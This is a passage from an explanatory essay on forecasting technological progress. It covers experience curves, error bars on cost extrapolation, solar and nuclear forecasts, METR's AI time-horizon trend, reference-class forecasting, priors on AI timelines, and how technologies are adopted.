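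*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) points out that the two laws can be compatible. If cumulative production grows exponentially at rate *g*, substituting *x = x₀·e^(gt)* into Wright's law gives a cost that falls exponentially at rate *wg*, which is Moore's law. For example, if *w* = 0.32 and *g* = 0.31, cumulative production doubles every 27 months and cost falls by about 10% a year. Cost then follows a straight line on a logarithmic graph against either time or cumulative production, so the analyst cannot tell from the data which of the two is responsible.

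The laws give different forecasts only when the growth rate of production changes. If annual output in this example stopped growing, cumulative production after ten years would be about four times today's level. Wright's law would put the cost at 63% of today's, and Moore's law would put it at 37%.

A government deciding whether to subsidise early buyers needs to know why costs are falling. If production lowers costs, subsidies make the product cheaper sooner. If costs fall because of research that would have happened anyway, the government could wait. Falling costs can also increase production, since people buy more of something when it gets cheaper. A smooth experience curve is therefore weaker evidence for subsidies than it looks.

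### Testing the forecasts

Nagy, Farmer, Bui and Trancik (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested how well six formulas could forecast later costs from earlier data on the costs and production of 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The two performed similarly because production had usually grown exponentially.

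The errors grew with the length of the forecast. The study's summary, quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), puts the typical growth at 2.5% a year, but that figure is for the square root of the error in the logarithm of cost, so it doesn't mean that a ten-year forecast is wrong by 25%.

A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law underestimated a cost, the other usually did too, by a similar amount. An analyst without production data therefore loses little accuracy by forecasting from time alone, as long as production keeps growing at about the same rate.

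Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how wrong such forecasts usually are. They treated the logarithm of cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

*yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ*

Each year the logarithm changes by an average amount *μ*, called the drift, plus a random shock *n* with standard deviation *K*. Unlike deviations from a fitted trend line, these shocks don't fade. If a shortage raises the price this year, the forecast starts from the higher price.

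The forecast for *τ* years ahead adds *μτ* to the latest value. It can go wrong because new shocks accumulate, which contributes *K²τ* to the variance of the error. The analyst has also estimated *μ* from only *m* yearly changes. That estimate has a variance of *K²/m*, and the mistake grows with every year of the forecast, which contributes *K²τ²/m*. Together:

*variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)*

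The researchers tested this formula on 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each using only six years of prices and looking up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicted, but were about twice as large. The shocks were correlated, with a year of unusually fast improvement tending to precede another. Adding a correlation parameter, *θ*, with a value of 0.63 made the formula match the errors at nearly every horizon. This was partly because the researchers chose that value to fit the errors, though no single value was guaranteed to work at all 20 horizons.

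Forecasts based on longer histories were more accurate. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, there was some sign that progress was slower than expected, but few series were long enough to test this.

The sample is less varied than its size suggests, since 39 of the 53 technologies were chemicals or metals. Farmer and Lafond also removed 13 of their original 66 technologies because their costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record. One was nuclear electricity in the United States, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known to leave it out. The measured errors therefore apply to technologies whose costs will fall over the long run, and a forecaster faces the additional risk of picking one whose costs won't.

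### A forecast with error bars

Suppose a technology's costs have fallen by about 10% a year for 30 years, with yearly noise of 0.15 in the logarithm of cost. Then *μ* = −0.10, *K* = 0.15 and *m* = 30. After ten years the central forecast is e^(−1), or about 0.37, times today's cost.

If the shocks are independent, the variance is 0.15² × (10 + 100/30) = 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.55. The 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of −1 on the logarithmic scale, which gives costs between 0.13 and 1.08 of today's. Farmer and Lafond reject independence, however. In their corrected formula, the bracket (*τ* + *τ²/m*) becomes

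*[−2θ + (1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)*

With *θ* = 0.63, this raises the standard deviation to 0.74 and widens the range to 0.09–1.56. The table gives costs as multiples of today's cost.

| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95% range, independent shocks | 95% range, *θ* = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.30–1.23 | 0.24–1.54 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.13–1.08 | 0.09–1.56 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.02–0.74 | 0.01–1.36 |

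Even after three decades of steady improvement, there is about a 9% chance that the technology will cost more in ten years than it does now. If the shocks were independent, the chance would be only 3%.

These are close to the figures for solar modules. From 33 yearly changes in price up to 2013, Farmer and Lafond estimated a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Their formula also gives a central forecast for 2024 of 27 cents a watt in 2013 money, with a 95% range from 6 cents to $1.24. In late 2024 Chinese factories were selling modules for around 10 cents a watt, or about 7 cents in 2013 money. The forecast was for a slightly different price series, but the actual price was apparently near the bottom of the range, so the extrapolation was too cautious.

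### How official scenarios underestimated solar power

The official scenarios were even more cautious. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and in the main scenario of the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*, this rose to 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016. The scenario implied growth of about 12% a year, but the actual rate was about 40%.

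In this scenario, the agency worked out what would happen under existing policies, and governments later adopted stronger ones. The agency did not present the numbers as forecasts, but planners often used them that way, and later editions erred in the same direction.

*Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (Way, Ives, Mealy and Farmer, 2022) found the same pattern in costs. It collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020, taken from the large models that inform climate policy. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none exceeded 6%, but costs actually fell by about 15% a year. If Wright's law is roughly right, the two errors reinforced each other, because a model that projects too little construction will also project too little cost reduction, and the high projected cost of solar power then leads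 it to project less construction.

Official forecasts can also be too optimistic. For several decades, American forecasts of the cost of nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three, according to a study that Farmer and Lafond cite. In both cases the forecasters would have done better to give more weight to the recorded trend.

Way and colleagues then extrapolated the costs of solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen from water), with error bars based on tests like those above. They compared a fast transition to clean energy, a slow one and no transition. The fast transition would probably save many trillions of dollars compared with continuing to rely on fossil fuels, even without counting climate damage. It was cheaper largely because building more of these technologies moves them further along their experience curves. The saving therefore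 depends on production causing much of the fall in cost, the part of Wright's law that the forecasting tests can't confirm.

### When trends break

Farmer and Lafond's error estimates come from past cost data that include many interruptions, so their error bars already allow for an ordinary break in trend. An analyst who can see a particular obstacle ahead should still adjust the forecast.

Physical limits are one such obstacle. The clock speed of computer processors rose about a thousandfold between the 1970s and the early 2000s, then nearly stopped rising because faster chips became too hot. Manufacturers kept fitting more transistors on each chip and used them to build several processors side by side. Forecasts that extrapolated the earlier trends would have been about right for the number of transistors after 2005 but far too high for clock speed.

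The cost of materials can also halt a trend. Solar modules stopped getting cheaper in the mid-2000s, when manufacturers ran short of purified silicon, but prices fell quickly once new silicon plants opened. The limit on coal power has lasted longer, because the price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years without any long-term trend. Improvements in power stations could only lower the rest of the cost. If fuel makes up 40% of a product's cost and everything else gets 10% cheaper each year, the total falls to 61% of its starting level after ten years and 47% after twenty. The total can't fall below 40% unless fuel gets cheaper or the plant uses less of it.

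Sometimes a new method takes over just as an old one stops improving much. The management consultant Richard Foster argued in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986) that a technology's performance follows an S-curve when plotted against the effort spent on improving it. The S-curve of diffusion instead plots use over time. Foster argued that as the returns to effort diminish, firms should move to a newer technology with more room to improve, even if it still performs worse.

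Clayton Christensen, who studied the disk-drive industry in the early 1990s, found that this advice was hard to follow. Some manufacturers got much more out of an old type of recording head than others before replacing it, so the apparent limit depended partly on how hard a firm had tried to improve the technology. Sood and Tellis (2005), in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation*, examined 14 technologies in four markets, including computer memory and printers. The performance of most stayed flat for long periods and then jumped, instead of following a single S-curve, and rival technologies overtook each other more than once. A firm that mistook a flat period for maturity could have abandoned a technology just before its next jump.

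One method can improve in irregular steps even while the job it does gets cheaper along the smooth exponential trend seen in the cost data, because engineers work on several methods and buyers switch to whichever is best. It is therefore usually safer to extrapolate the cost of the job, such as storing a gigabyte, than the performance of any one method.

### Why AI benchmarks stop being useful

AI ability has no natural unit like the watt or the gigabyte. Researchers mostly track it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A benchmark saturates when AI systems get nearly everything right. A score can't rise above 100%, so it levels off even if ability continues to grow.

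Suppose that ability increases by the same amount every year, and that each increase multiplies the odds of answering a typical question correctly by *e*, or about 2.7. A system that starts at 5% will then score about 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95% in the following years. Its score rises by 23 points in each of the two middle years but by only 7 in the last. Anyone who judged the technology by this score would conclude that progress was ending, even though ability was still growing at the same rate and the score was only nearing its maximum.

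The usual remedy is a harder test, but its scores can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the result as a series of short lines that nobody can join into a long trend. High scores also don't always mean that a model is useful. By 2018 language models had beaten people on a reading-comprehension benchmark, but they were still useless for most tasks.

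### The time-horizon trend

METR's time horizon is an attempt to put easy and hard tests on one scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation builds it. Researchers assemble tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score automatically. They pay skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and take the geometric mean of the successful times. They then run each AI system several times on every task and fit a curve to its chance of success, *p*, on tasks that take people time *t*:

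*ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂ t*

At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). Raising the required success rate shortens the horizon. When *β* is 0.69, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a system that succeeds at 50% of eight-hour tasks succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks.

METR calculates each system's horizon without using its release date, then plots horizons against release dates to find the trend. In March 2025 the best public model had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks in January and estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate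 horizons grow about tenfold each year, compared with a little over threefold when they doubled every seven months.

The seven-month trend has therefore failed one test. It implied a horizon of about 7 hours by November 2026, and METR measured up to 27 hours, although on a newer and harder set of tasks. The models of 2024 and early 2025 alone had suggested a doubling time of about four months, which would have given 32 hours. The shorter history gave the better forecast here, probably because the methods had changed, whereas longer histories gave better forecasts of the cost of older technologies. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability began improving faster at about the time in 2024 when developers released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It warned that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are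 hard to check.

METR's measurements are uncertain for long tasks. Its January set had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or longer, but only 5 of those times were based on human attempts. The rest were estimates. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for one model. In May, METR warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then, and it has since added longer ones.

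METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR tended to give harder tasks to more skilled people, which can't be checked with the public data.

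Nguyen and Fithian (2026) argue in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that equal steps on METR's graph need not be equal steps in ability. They estimated how difficult 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems and compared this with how long the tasks took people. Difficulty hardly increased between tasks that took people 2 minutes and those that took 30, then rose steadily for longer tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

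Even so, the trend can help answer the earlier question of whether a public model will reach a horizon of 160 hours by the end of 2027. Getting there from 27 hours takes about 2.6 doublings, so at 3.6 months each, a model would reach 160 hours in late August 2027. The answer remains yes as long as the doubling time stays below about 5.2 months. But if the true horizon today is 2.3 times shorter than METR's estimate, a model would narrowly miss the deadline, reaching 160 hours in early January 2028. On this evidence, yes is more likely, but the margin is not large compared with the uncertainty in the measure.

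### Benchmark tasks and real work

A 27-hour time horizon doesn't mean that an AI system can replace an employee for 27 hours. METR likens the people it times to new hires or freelancers, who don't know the project. An employee who does might finish much sooner, which would give the same system a shorter horizon. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's list of the differences: a computer can score the tasks, none involves working with or against others, few require careful use of limited resources, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will replace workers.

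METR's November update added tasks that are harder to score, and Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on those too. But the models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

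Records from inside AI companies allow a more direct comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The 50% horizon on this work was therefore still no more than a few hours, far below 27 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* requires 80% success and puts the horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, more than 30 times shorter than estimates derived from benchmarks.

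Some of that ratio comes from the comparison itself, because the benchmark figure is extrapolated from a general index of AI ability rather than measured by METR. Naam's claim about the level is still well supported, and the two companies' records agree. The case for slow growth is weaker. Naam finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend. But OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so at those lower success rates, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. AI seems to be improving quickly at real research work, though from a much lower starting point, and its reliability seems to be improving more slowly.

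### Speed of improvement and eventual scale

Ranking technologies by their rate of improvement can misjudge their relative scale. Among the 53 technologies in Farmer and Lafond's test, the cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest, by about 57% a year, while the cost of aluminium fell by about 2% a year. Sequencing has transformed parts of biology, but aluminium is used in aircraft, window frames, power lines and drinks cans, and its industry is many times larger.

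A cost trend can be used to predict when a product will reach a given price, but not how much of it people will buy at that price. Economists measure how strongly buyers respond to price with the price elasticity of demand, *ε*. If the price is multiplied by *r* and the elasticity is constant, the quantity sold is multiplied by *r^(−ε)* and total spending by *r^(1−ε)*. In the earlier forecast, cost falls to 0.37 of its present level in ten years. If prices fall by the same proportion and the elasticity is 0.5, people buy 1.6 times as much and spend 39% less in total. If the elasticity is 2, they buy 7.3 times as much and spend 2.7 times as much in total.

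Fast improvement seems to help a technology spread. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (Woo and Magee, 2017) compared 18 products in the United States, from cars to medical scanners, and found that those based on faster-improving technologies spread faster. But all 18 eventually reached more than half of their potential users, so the comparison includes no products that improved quickly but failed to find a market. Adoption slowed once most people who wanted a product already had one, and Woo and Magee found that the underlying technologies kept improving at the same pace afterwards.

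As a guide to the scale of AI, the time horizon has the same limitation. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, public models will soon complete month-long software tasks with checkable answers. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all the tasks people are paid to do, and a trend in software can't show how much of that work AI will eventually do.

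## Estimating eventual scale from comparison cases

Growth curves and cost trends don't show how large a young technology will eventually become. Another approach is to look at how large other technologies became after a similar start. People arguing about the scale of AI often do this informally by calling it the new electricity or the next dot-com bubble. Reference-class forecasting is a stricter version that compares the new case with a set of past cases instead of one memorable example.

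### The outside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a school textbook on decision-making. Its members, including the curriculum expert Seymour Fox, expected to finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked Fox how similar teams had fared. As Kahneman recalled in McKinsey Quarterly, Fox estimated that 40% had failed and the others had taken seven to ten years. Fox already knew of these teams when he made his two-year forecast for the textbook, which ended up taking eight years.

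In Kahneman and Amos Tversky's terms, a forecaster takes the inside view by working from the details of a plan, and the outside view by working from the results of similar cases. To take the outside view, the forecaster picks a reference class, finds the distribution of outcomes in it, and places the new case at a suitable point in that distribution. Collins quotes these three steps in *The outside view* from a 2003 article by Lovallo and Kahneman.

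*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) presented the first practical use, a forecast of the costs of large transport projects. Under the British guidance that grew out of this work, a railway that engineers price at £1 billion needs a budget of £1.4 billion for a 50% chance of staying within it and about £1.57 billion for an 80% chance.

*Reference class forecasting*, by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, reviewed 61 studies of the method and found mostly favourable results. Bayram and Al-Jibouri, for example, tested it on 420 public buildings in Turkey. It gave the most accurate cost forecasts before design work began, but other statistical methods did better once detailed designs existed. Its early accuracy is encouraging for new technologies, about which forecasters know few details. Jenkins and co-authors, however, found that applying the method to 57 hydroelectric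 dams screened out some loss-making dams but also some worthwhile ones, and brought no overall economic gain.

Past technologies differ in almost every respect, unlike past railways, which are numerous and fairly alike. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam found that forecasts for 52 projects became more accurate when the past projects used for comparison shared more properties with the new one, but also less reliable, because fewer past projects qualified. For a technology such as AI, requiring a close match on every property would leave no cases to compare.

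### Which class does a new technology belong to?

The widest comparison class is all patented inventions. The United States has granted more than 12 million patents since 1836. Even if a hundred of those inventions had transformed the economy, the base rate would be below one in 100,000. That rate is little help in judging AI or solar power, because most patents cover small improvements that nobody expected to change the world.

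A more relevant class is technologies that people hailed as revolutionary, but nobody keeps a complete list. The consultancy Gartner publishes yearly "hype cycle" charts of promising technologies. In the charts from 2000 to 2016, the investor Michael Mullany counted more than 200 technologies, about 50 of which appeared in only one year. If ten of the 200 eventually change much of the economy, which is only a guess, the base rate is 5%.

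The narrowest class is general-purpose technologies. In their 2005 book *Economic Transformations*, Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 transforming technologies since farming began.

| Period | Transforming technologies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Prehistory to the Middle Ages | Domesticated plants, domesticated animals, ore smelting, wheel, writing, bronze, iron, water wheel | 8 |
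| 15th and 16th centuries | Three-masted sailing ship, printing | 2 |
| Late 18th and 19th centuries | Steam engine, factory system, railway, iron steamship, internal combustion engine, electricity | 6 |
| 20th century | Motor vehicle, aeroplane, mass production, computer, lean production, internet, biotechnology | 7 |
| 21st century | Nanotechnology | 1 |

On this count the twentieth century produced a transforming technology about every 14 years. But Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, acknowledge that some scholars recognise only two or three since the industrial revolution, or about one a century. Mokyr (2006), reviewing *Economic Transformations*, asked why the wheel qualifies when the screw, the pulley and the ball bearing do not. The list also includes nanotechnology, whose economy-wide effects were still only a forecast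 in 2005.

Whether a young technology belongs in this class also becomes clear only late. The usual three features are wide use, continued improvement and further inventions. Bekar and colleagues add that the technology must develop together with those that support it, help transform society and have no close substitute. They say the electronic computer clearly did not meet these criteria in 1950 and clearly did by 1990. Hydrogen fuel cells had much of the potential but never became efficient enough to spread widely.

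IMF (2025) considers AI a likely general-purpose technology. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) points out that such technologies keep raising productivity growth for a long time, whereas the effect of some other innovations fades once the market is saturated. The classification therefore matters for scale, if it is right. But a technology must spread widely to count as general-purpose, so classifying AI this way assumes much of what the forecaster is trying to find out. General-purpose technologies also don't always cause upheaval. Lasers meet all six criteria, according to Bekar and colleagues, but caused little disruption because they fitted into the existing economy.

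### Combining the base rate with the evidence

A base rate is a starting point, or prior, which evidence about the new case should change. The update is easiest to calculate in odds, where a probability of 20% is 20 to 80. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the updated odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the technology is transformative than if it is not.

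Suppose a technology has grown quickly and found users in many industries, and that this is six times more likely for a transformative technology than for one that isn't. The factor of six and the three priors below are illustrative.

| Prior probability | Prior odds | Odds after the evidence | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 6 to 99 | 6% |
| 5% | 5 to 95 | 30 to 95 | 24% |
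| 20% | 20 to 80 | 120 to 80 | 60% |

Two analysts who agree about the evidence can therefore end up at 6% and 60% if they choose different comparison classes. Changing the prior from 1% to 20% multiplies the odds by about 25, while the evidence multiplies them by about 6.

A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would bring the two analysts to 27% and 90%. But independent evidence is hard to find, because investment, publications and press coverage tend to rise together. Analysts also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the reference class is technologies hailed as revolutionary, the prior already includes excitement about the new one.

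### A prior for something that has never happened

Some outcomes have no base rate because they have never occurred. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating a probability from a record of trials alone. He assumed that each trial had the same unknown chance of success, and that every value of that chance was equally plausible before the first trial. After *n* failures and no successes, his rule of succession gives the next trial a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success.

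Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to artificial general intelligence, defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person at no greater cost. The field of AI began in 1956, so by 2020 it had gone 64 years without success, and the rule gave a 1/66 chance of success in the next year. The chance of 16 more years of failure was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or 80%. That left a 20% chance of success by 2036.

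Davidson rejects this answer. In 1956 the same rule would have given the new field a 50% chance of success in its first year and 91% within ten years. Counting each month as a trial, instead of each year, would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%, although nothing about the research had changed.

His "semi-informative" prior replaces the 50% with a lower first-trial probability, 1/*N*. In the version he mostly uses, the chance of success within the next *m* years, after *n* years of failure, works out as

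*m/(N + n + m − 1)*

Laplace's rule is the case *N* = 2, which again gives 16/81, or 20%. Davidson's central choice of *N* = 300 gives 16/379, or 4%.

Davidson chose *N* by comparing four reference classes, though he considers the arguments from all four weak. He found 11 ambitious technologies that a scientific field had set out to build and eventually did, in a median time of 75 years. Allowing for the failures missing from that list, he made a cautious estimate of 1/300 a year. From the record of notable mathematical conjectures, he estimated about 1/170. The other two classes gave upper limits. If only two past developments had transformed work and society as much as general AI might, the figure should be below 1/130. If fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020, it should be below about 1/100, because a higher figure would predict an implausible number of successes.

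The usual objection is that the answer depends on an arbitrary start date and unit of trial. A reader commenting on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of Davidson's method, doubted that a "first trial" means anything definite. The objection is serious for Laplace's rule, under which moving the start date from 1800 to 2000 raises the chance of success by 2036 from 7% to 43%.

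Davidson replies that the first-trial probability should come from a judgement about a fixed period, such as a 10% chance of success in the first 20 years. Dividing those years into months then makes almost no difference to the estimate. The start date also matters less, because decades of failure are hardly surprising if the chance was low to begin with. With *N* = 300, starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the estimate only from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC would lower it to 0.2% if every year counted equally, but only to about 3% if ancient years counted for less because technology advanced slowly then.

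This answers the objection to months and years, but the unit still matters when it reflects a view of what drives progress. Davidson's central estimate rises to 8% if each trial is a 1% increase in total research effort, and to 15% if it is a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. Changing *N* from 1,000 to 100 raises the calendar-year estimate from 1.5% to 9%, so the choice of reference class still strongly affects the result. His overall estimate was 8%, and other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

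The method deliberately leaves out how capable AI systems have become, so an analyst has to add that evidence afterwards. Anyone who still used 8% in late 2026 would be ignoring public models that complete software tasks longer than a working day.

### Nuclear power

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". In 1962 the commission expected nuclear plants to generate about half of American electricity by 2000. By the early 1970s it was forecasting roughly 1,000 gigawatts of American nuclear capacity for 2000, and in 1974 the International Atomic Energy Agency forecast more than 4,000 gigawatts worldwide.

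The early evidence seemed to support them. American utilities ordered about fifty reactors in 1966 and 1967. But manufacturers had started the rush by offering complete plants at a fixed price, and they lost heavily on those contracts, so the prices were a misleading guide to what reactors cost.

In 2000 the United States had about 98 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, a tenth of the forecast, and the world had about 350. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17.5% in 1996 and had fallen to about 9% by 2024.

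Much of the error came from overestimating demand for electricity. American electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, and planners expected this to continue. After the oil crisis of 1973, growth slowed to less than 3%. Over 27 years, 7% growth would have multiplied demand by more than six, but demand only doubled. The forecast of 1,000 gigawatts for nuclear power alone exceeded the country's entire generating capacity in 2000, about 810 gigawatts. Very roughly, the overestimate of demand explains a factor of three in the tenfold error, and nuclear power's smaller-than-expected share explains the rest.

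Nuclear power's share was smaller mainly because reactors cost about three times as much as forecast. Utilities ordered many different designs, and regulators changed the safety rules during construction. Building times grew from about six years to more than ten, and all that time utilities paid high interest on plants that weren't yet earning anything. In 1983 a group of public utilities in Washington State defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two unfinished reactors.

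The American nuclear boom was over before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, although people often blame the accident for ending it. It did lead to stricter rules and more delays. Utilities ordered no reactors between the accident and the end of the century, and they eventually cancelled every one they had ordered from 1974 to 1978.

France shows that much greater use of nuclear power was possible. Its state-owned utility built a few standard designs in large numbers, and by about 1990 nuclear plants supplied three-quarters of the country's electricity. The American forecasters were right that reactors would work, but wrong about how much electricity people would want and what reactors would cost under American methods of building and financing them.

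### Supersonic airliners and mobile phones

In the late 1960s the US Federal Aviation Administration expected American manufacturers to sell about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. Congress stopped funding the American project in 1971. Britain and France finished theirs, Concorde. Airlines had reserved more than 70, but only 14 entered service, all with the two countries' national airlines, which retired them in 2003. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound, as its designers had promised, but it used far more fuel per passenger than an ordinary jet, and bans on sonic booms over land closed many of the best routes. Boeing designed the 747 so that airlines could use it for freight once supersonic aircraft took its passengers, and went on to build more than 1,500.

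Forecasters made the opposite mistake with mobile phones. In the early 1980s the consultancy McKinsey reportedly told the telephone company AT&T to expect about 900,000 American subscribers by 2000, but there were more than 100 million. Phones in the early 1980s were heavy and expensive and had short battery lives, so the forecast might have been about right if they had not improved.

According to the National Research Council, forecasters overlook important technologies either because they fail to see how large a change is possible, as with the jet engine, or because the market is not obvious, as with the World Wide Web. The Council also cites GPS, which the US military developed for its own needs. Civilians were using it before it was fully operational, and its later uses included finding lost pets and managing lorry fleets. An estimate based on the original purpose would have missed most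 of the eventual market.

### Why lists of successes mislead

Every technology on Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's list eventually succeeded or, in the case of nanotechnology, was expected to. Such lists make new technologies look promising, because it is easy to find something they share with the famous ones. Many famous technologies were crude and expensive at first, for instance, and experts dismissed some of them.

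Suppose that 20 of 1,000 new technologies eventually transform the economy, and that all 20 start out crude and expensive. If 800 of the other 980 do too, knowing that a technology started this way raises its probability of success only from 2% to 2.4% (20/820). Someone who studied just the 20 successes would see this feature in every case and might think it important. The analyst has to know how common the feature is among the failures to judge how strongly it predicts success.

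Failures are harder to study because they leave fewer records and because researchers excluded most of them from the growth and cost histories discussed earlier. Famous disappointments mislead in the other direction. People remember Concorde because so much was expected of it, and a comparison class made up of such cases would make every new technology look overrated.

One remedy is to start from a list made before the outcomes were known. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that fewer than half of them had arrived on time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had. A forecaster who used the overall rate for a computing technology would have been too pessimistic.

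### Choosing good comparison cases

In the studies that Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed, reference classes helped only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. The similarities that matter are the ones that affect the outcome. Solar and nuclear power both produce electricity without burning fuel, but they get cheaper in different ways. Factories make millions of identical solar panels, whereas construction crews assemble most reactors on site over many years. Computer chips and batteries are also mass-produced in factories, so they are better guides to the future cost of solar panels than reactors are.

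The cases should also share the bottleneck that limits growth. A company can copy an AI model at almost no cost, so the slow construction of reactors is a poor guide to how fast an existing model can reach new users. Reactor construction is more relevant to forecasts of computing capacity, because data centres need power supplies, grid connections and billions of dollars in advance. A past technology can therefore be a good comparison for one part of a forecast and a bad one for another.

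Finally, the analyst should choose the cases before looking at how they turned out. People who already know where history led can pick milestones that form a smooth, accelerating curve, and a different choice might show no acceleration. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes over whether AI will transform society depend more on people's views of history than on technical disagreements. It describes how the historian Henry Adams predicted in 1909, based on the growth of coal output, that technological progress would become almost vertical by 2025. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reaches a similar conclusion for the 2040s from a series of milestones that begins with the Big Bang.

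To guard against this, the analyst can write down the criteria for inclusion, list every case that meets them, and only then collect the outcomes. Two reasonable sets of criteria may still produce different base rates. If the base rates were 5% and 20%, as in the earlier example, the analyst should report a probability of 24 to 60% rather than choose the class that gives the answer they prefer.

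## Estimating how long adoption takes

Comparison cases can suggest how large a technology will become, but large technologies have spread at very different speeds. Electric motors first drove factory machinery in about 1883 and took until 1919 to supply half the power in American factories. Fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks, launched in 2009, covered more than 80% of the world's population by 2020. Part of that difference is real, since phone companies could add 4G to masts they already had. But the two figures also measure different things, because the 4G figure includes people who live within range of a network but don't use it.

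### From invention to diffusion

An invention is a method that works for the first time. Innovation, as economists use the word, turns it into a product that people can buy and use. Adoption is the decision of a person, firm or country to start using the product, and diffusion is its spread through a population or an economy. *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk by the computer scientist Narayanan based on work with Sayash Kapoor, applies a similar scheme to AI and gives each step its own measure. The table combines these measures with the usual causes of delay.

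| Step | Common causes of delay | Measure for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Hard research problems, and researchers crowding into the same few ideas | Benchmarks |
| Innovation | Unreliable performance, high cost, safety testing | Trials of how much a product helps its users |
| Adoption | Price, missing equipment, lack of skills | Surveys of use |
| Diffusion | Reorganisation, laws, old equipment that still works | Economic statistics |

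Cost held solar power back the longest. Bell Labs made the first practical silicon cell in 1954, and satellites carried solar cells from 1958 because price hardly mattered in space, but power companies bought few panels until the 2000s. Now the longest delay is often the wait for complementary equipment such as grid connections, and cheaper panels don't shorten it. A developer in the United States can build a solar farm in about a year, but the typical project completed in 2023 had applied for its grid connection nearly five years earlier.

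Safety testing can make the steps depend on each other. Google began its self-driving car project in 2009, and its successor, Waymo, did not open a fully driverless service to the public until 2020. The developers needed experience on real roads to make the cars reliable, but they could not put many cars on the road until the cars were reliable.

### Why electric motors took forty years to pay off

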